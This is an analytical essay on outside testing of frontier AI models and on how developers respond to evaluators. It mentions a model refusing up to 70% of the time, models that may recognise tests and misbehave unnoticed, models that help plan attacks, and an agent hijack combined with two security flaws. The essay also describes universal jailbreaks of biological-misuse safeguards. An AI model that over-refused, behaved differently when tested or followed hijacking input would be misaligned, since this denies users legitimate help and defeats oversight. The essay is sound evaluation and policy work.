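| What would change their view | Evidence that outbreaks often go unnoticed for longer | A realistic exercise in which the authorities stop the spread in time |

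Averaging the two estimates would give 16 deaths a year, a figure neither side believes, and would hide the reason for the disagreement. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance suggests that banks use their records to track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". The developer could keep a similar log of the challengers' recommendation, its response, and any decision to go ahead anyway.

The limit of ten deaths a year falls between the two estimates, so whether the assistant passes depends on which one is used. If both were below the limit, the two sides could record the disagreement and move on. The protocol uses the higher estimate by default, as Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook does. It also requires challengers to describe how the larger outbreak would happen, so that they can't block a release just by naming a huge number. If they can describe it, the developer has to reduce the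 added risk by another 58%, find better evidence about severity, or ask for an exception.

The company's board decides on exceptions, because the team that built the assistant has too much at stake. The directors hear from the challengers directly before they vote, but the challengers can't forbid a release. If the board approves a release at 24 expected deaths a year, the company must publish the directors' reasons alongside the challengers' estimate.

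The directors may also want the release, so a regulator with the power to stop it would provide a stronger check. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could keep enough experts to do the audits themselves. They favor having private auditors do the work while governments set the standards and punish negligent or misleading audits. If no law required it, this protocol would depend on a contract with the developer, who could refuse to renew it after a bad report.

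## What has outside challenge changed, and what do the rules require?

Outsiders have tested leading AI models since at least March 2023, when METR published its work on GPT-4 and Claude. They have found serious flaws, and companies have fixed some of them within a day. It's much harder to find a case where an outsider made a company raise its estimate of the harm or hold back a release.

### Government tests of OpenAI's products

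OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements.

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, and found two that nobody had reported. At first the team thought other protections would stop attackers from using either one. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

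A tester who had reported the two flaws on the day they were found would probably have rated both as minor. CAISI had misjudged how easy the flaws were to exploit, not how much damage they could cause. But a flaw that seems impossible to exploit usually gets a low severity rating, and a busy developer may leave it unfixed for months. CAISI corrected its mistake because its team knew both conventional hacking and attacks on AI models, and because it kept working on flaws it had already dismissed, which a team with only four days might not have done.

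Britain's institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it things no ordinary attacker would have, including unreleased versions of the safeguards, the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse, and accounts exempt from bans. After the institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again.

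The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, fixing how it enforced its rules, or retraining its filters. Some weaknesses were configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without setting off the filters.

By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI concludes that an attacker would probably be banned before finishing. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so this prediction wasn't tested, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps opening new accounts.

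Both governments have endorsed this account in general terms. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, cites concrete security improvements from the work. But NIST and the AI Security Institute both send readers to the companies' posts for details, so each company wrote the fullest public account of its own test. OpenAI's post doesn't give success rates from before and after the fixes to the biological safeguards. It also mentions no delay to either release, and says the British work wasn't tied to a particular launch.

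### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons with little resistance. It also found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models.

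OpenAI found that Claude was good at following complex instructions but more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. In tests of whether models make things up, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. These refusals avoided false statements but made it much less useful.

Competitors have skills that other outsiders often lack, and they don't depend on the tested company for fees. They gain if the other company looks bad, but in an exchange each knows that its rival is about to publish findings about its models too. Anthropic's other findings are more believable because it reported a result unflattering to itself. It also admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial.

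The exchange left out GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, according to Mezha's Ukrainian report *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms. The Decoder does not mention either company changing a safeguard in response to the exchange, so the public learned something about the models but not whether the exchange made them safer.

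### METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also challenge a company's written case for safety. Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that the danger from its models is low, and it has asked METR to review several of these reports. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe.

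In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

METR disagreed more sharply with another report Anthropic had written in February, about the danger that AI systems could take over research and development, including building better AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it met the threshold.

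METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey couldn't support that conclusion. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at zero.

Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then counted all of them as saying the model fell short. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but double-checking only the worrying answers can only lower the company's estimate. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer, which readers couldn't have discovered from the published report.

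METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if people still chose the direction of research but AI carried out all the experiments.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said that Anthropic's report didn't show it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody had it when Anthropic released the model, so an outside review that depends on months of uneventful use can't inform the decision to release.

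METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, so it wrote a second version of its review that assumed the correction. The correction removed two of METR's objections but not the main ones. Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) from August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. METR's criticism may have contributed to that update, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

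### A threshold that may already have been crossed

For the August report, Anthropic let METR examine internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said its models hadn't reached this threshold.

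METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The measurements were close enough to the threshold for either side to defend its view. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR's best overall guess was a doubling of the pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of two.

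These figures describe October, when Anthropic had newer models than in July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed by then. Anthropic set the threshold in its own policy, so an outsider who thinks the company has crossed it can say so but can't make the company act.

Readers can't easily judge the disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, particularly if AI progress is already dangerously fast. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, but the public has to take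 much of its reasoning on trust.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they based it only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

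Anthropic is more open to this kind of criticism than its policy requires. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so for the August report when thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

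### How companies responded to 179 serious findings

A few well-documented cases can't show what usually happens. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then looked for public evidence that the company had acted on each serious finding.

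| Stage of the count | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Bad results about a named model or developer that might be a safety hazard under companies' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met set criteria for a significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate response that the company credited to the evaluation | 25 |

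The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response on record. A response counted only if the company documented a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly linked it to the outside finding.

That definition is demanding, so companies may have responded to more than 14% of serious findings. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, because announcing the fix would draw attention to the weakness or because nobody thought to credit the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the share with a response would be 57%. Nobody outside the companies, including the study's authors, can tell whether they did.

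The count could also be too high. A company may credit an outside evaluator for a change it was going to make anyway. And a published response doesn't prove that the fix worked. Someone would have to test it with new attacks.

Some of the most successful work may not appear in the count. If an evaluator reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before anyone publishes, the researchers may have no public finding to collect. Britain's institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, but OpenAI's post describes only a few of them, in general terms. So 14% is a minimum for how often companies responded to the serious findings that evaluators published, but the rate for all outside testing could be higher or lower.

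The study counts specific mitigations, so it wouldn't count a company that raised its estimate of how many people a model could harm but changed nothing else. There is no comparable count for severity ratings.

Governments did little more with the findings than companies did. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 had influenced policy in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that calls for wider access for evaluators, so he already had a view on the question. Still, the counting rules are explicit enough that someone who disagrees with them can apply different ones.

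### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

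In principle, this is the strongest form of outside challenge available, because the developer can't pick the examiner or end the contract. But it depends on the Commission having enough people who can examine an advanced model. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice doubted that it did. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the leading companies.

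The Act doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators. NPR describes doing so as a recommendation and reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation.

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it started looking for evaluators early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

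Both exemptions are reasonable in purpose, since experts are scarce and a full outside evaluation of every minor update would waste their time. But the first relies on the developer's judgement that the new model resembles the old one, which an outsider might dispute. The second could apply often because the field is so small. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A company that starts looking for evaluators that late shouldn't qualify for the exemption, but the AI Office would have to notice the delay.

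Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. A company could therefore hire a qualified evaluator, give it very little access, and still argue that the company had complied.

American states are moving towards audits more slowly. Illinois's SB 315 calls for audits from 2028, so companies will release many more models before the first audit. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help a company or regulator find someone qualified but doesn't by itself give a company a reason to hire them.

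### What companies have promised

In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR reports that it signalled no government regulation for now.

Anthropic had already gone further that month, announcing that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first embedded partnership. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment, but NPR says only that he was interested.

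Someone who works inside a company for months can see how it chooses its assumptions, which a team with a few days and a list of prompts can't. But Accenture already has a business relationship with Anthropic and promotes its AI tools to other businesses. An Accenture evaluator who concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell would create a problem for colleagues who sell it. The two companies' press releases didn't mention this possible conflict of interest.

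Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reached a conclusion that the company hadn't, which suggests that access can produce useful results. METR's experience also shows that an evaluator can see a great deal without being able to show the public why it reached its conclusions.

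Companies can weaken voluntary promises at any time. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

### Does outside testing earn the trust it creates?

The best argument for outside testing is that it has found things the companies missed. CAISI found a way into ChatGPT Agent even though OpenAI had its own security team and had tested the agent internally. METR found that an Anthropic report, which the company had already reviewed internally, counted an employee as giving an answer they never gave. Even an evaluator that can't block a release can be useful if the company wants to know about its mistakes.

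Outside evaluators can also reassure people more credibly than a company about to release a model can. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. But Mallen also said it's very difficult to generalize results beyond the settings tested.

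The argument against outside testing is that a company can get credit for being tested without changing anything. It can announce that a respected organisation evaluated its model, and most people won't ask how long the evaluators had or what became of their findings. After METR's spring review, for example, a headline saying that METR agreed the risk was very low would have been true, but it would have left out METR's view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

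Access also gives companies some influence over which models get tested. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports by METR. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including all those on American companies' models. The three it produced alone covered Chinese models that anyone could download. The list gives no evidence that METR was lenient with its partners. But if an American company stopped cooperating, METR could tell the public much less about that company's unreleased models.

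Whether outside testing deserves its credibility seems to depend on what the outsider is challenging. OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws that CAISI found, because the fix took a day and attackers could have used the flaws against its customers. A company has much more to lose by accepting that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or that an attack would kill three times as many people as it assumed. The public record contains good examples of companies making easy fixes, but almost nothing on companies accepting these harder conclusions. In the best-known release decision in which outside evidence played a part, SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss instead helped OpenAI conclude that it could publish the model.

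A company could avoid some of this silence by publishing a list of the serious findings it received from outsiders, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The list could include the date of each finding, whether it changed a safeguard, an estimate or a release plan, and who checked the change. Such a list would have let the Belfer researchers distinguish the problems that companies quietly fixed from those they ignored.
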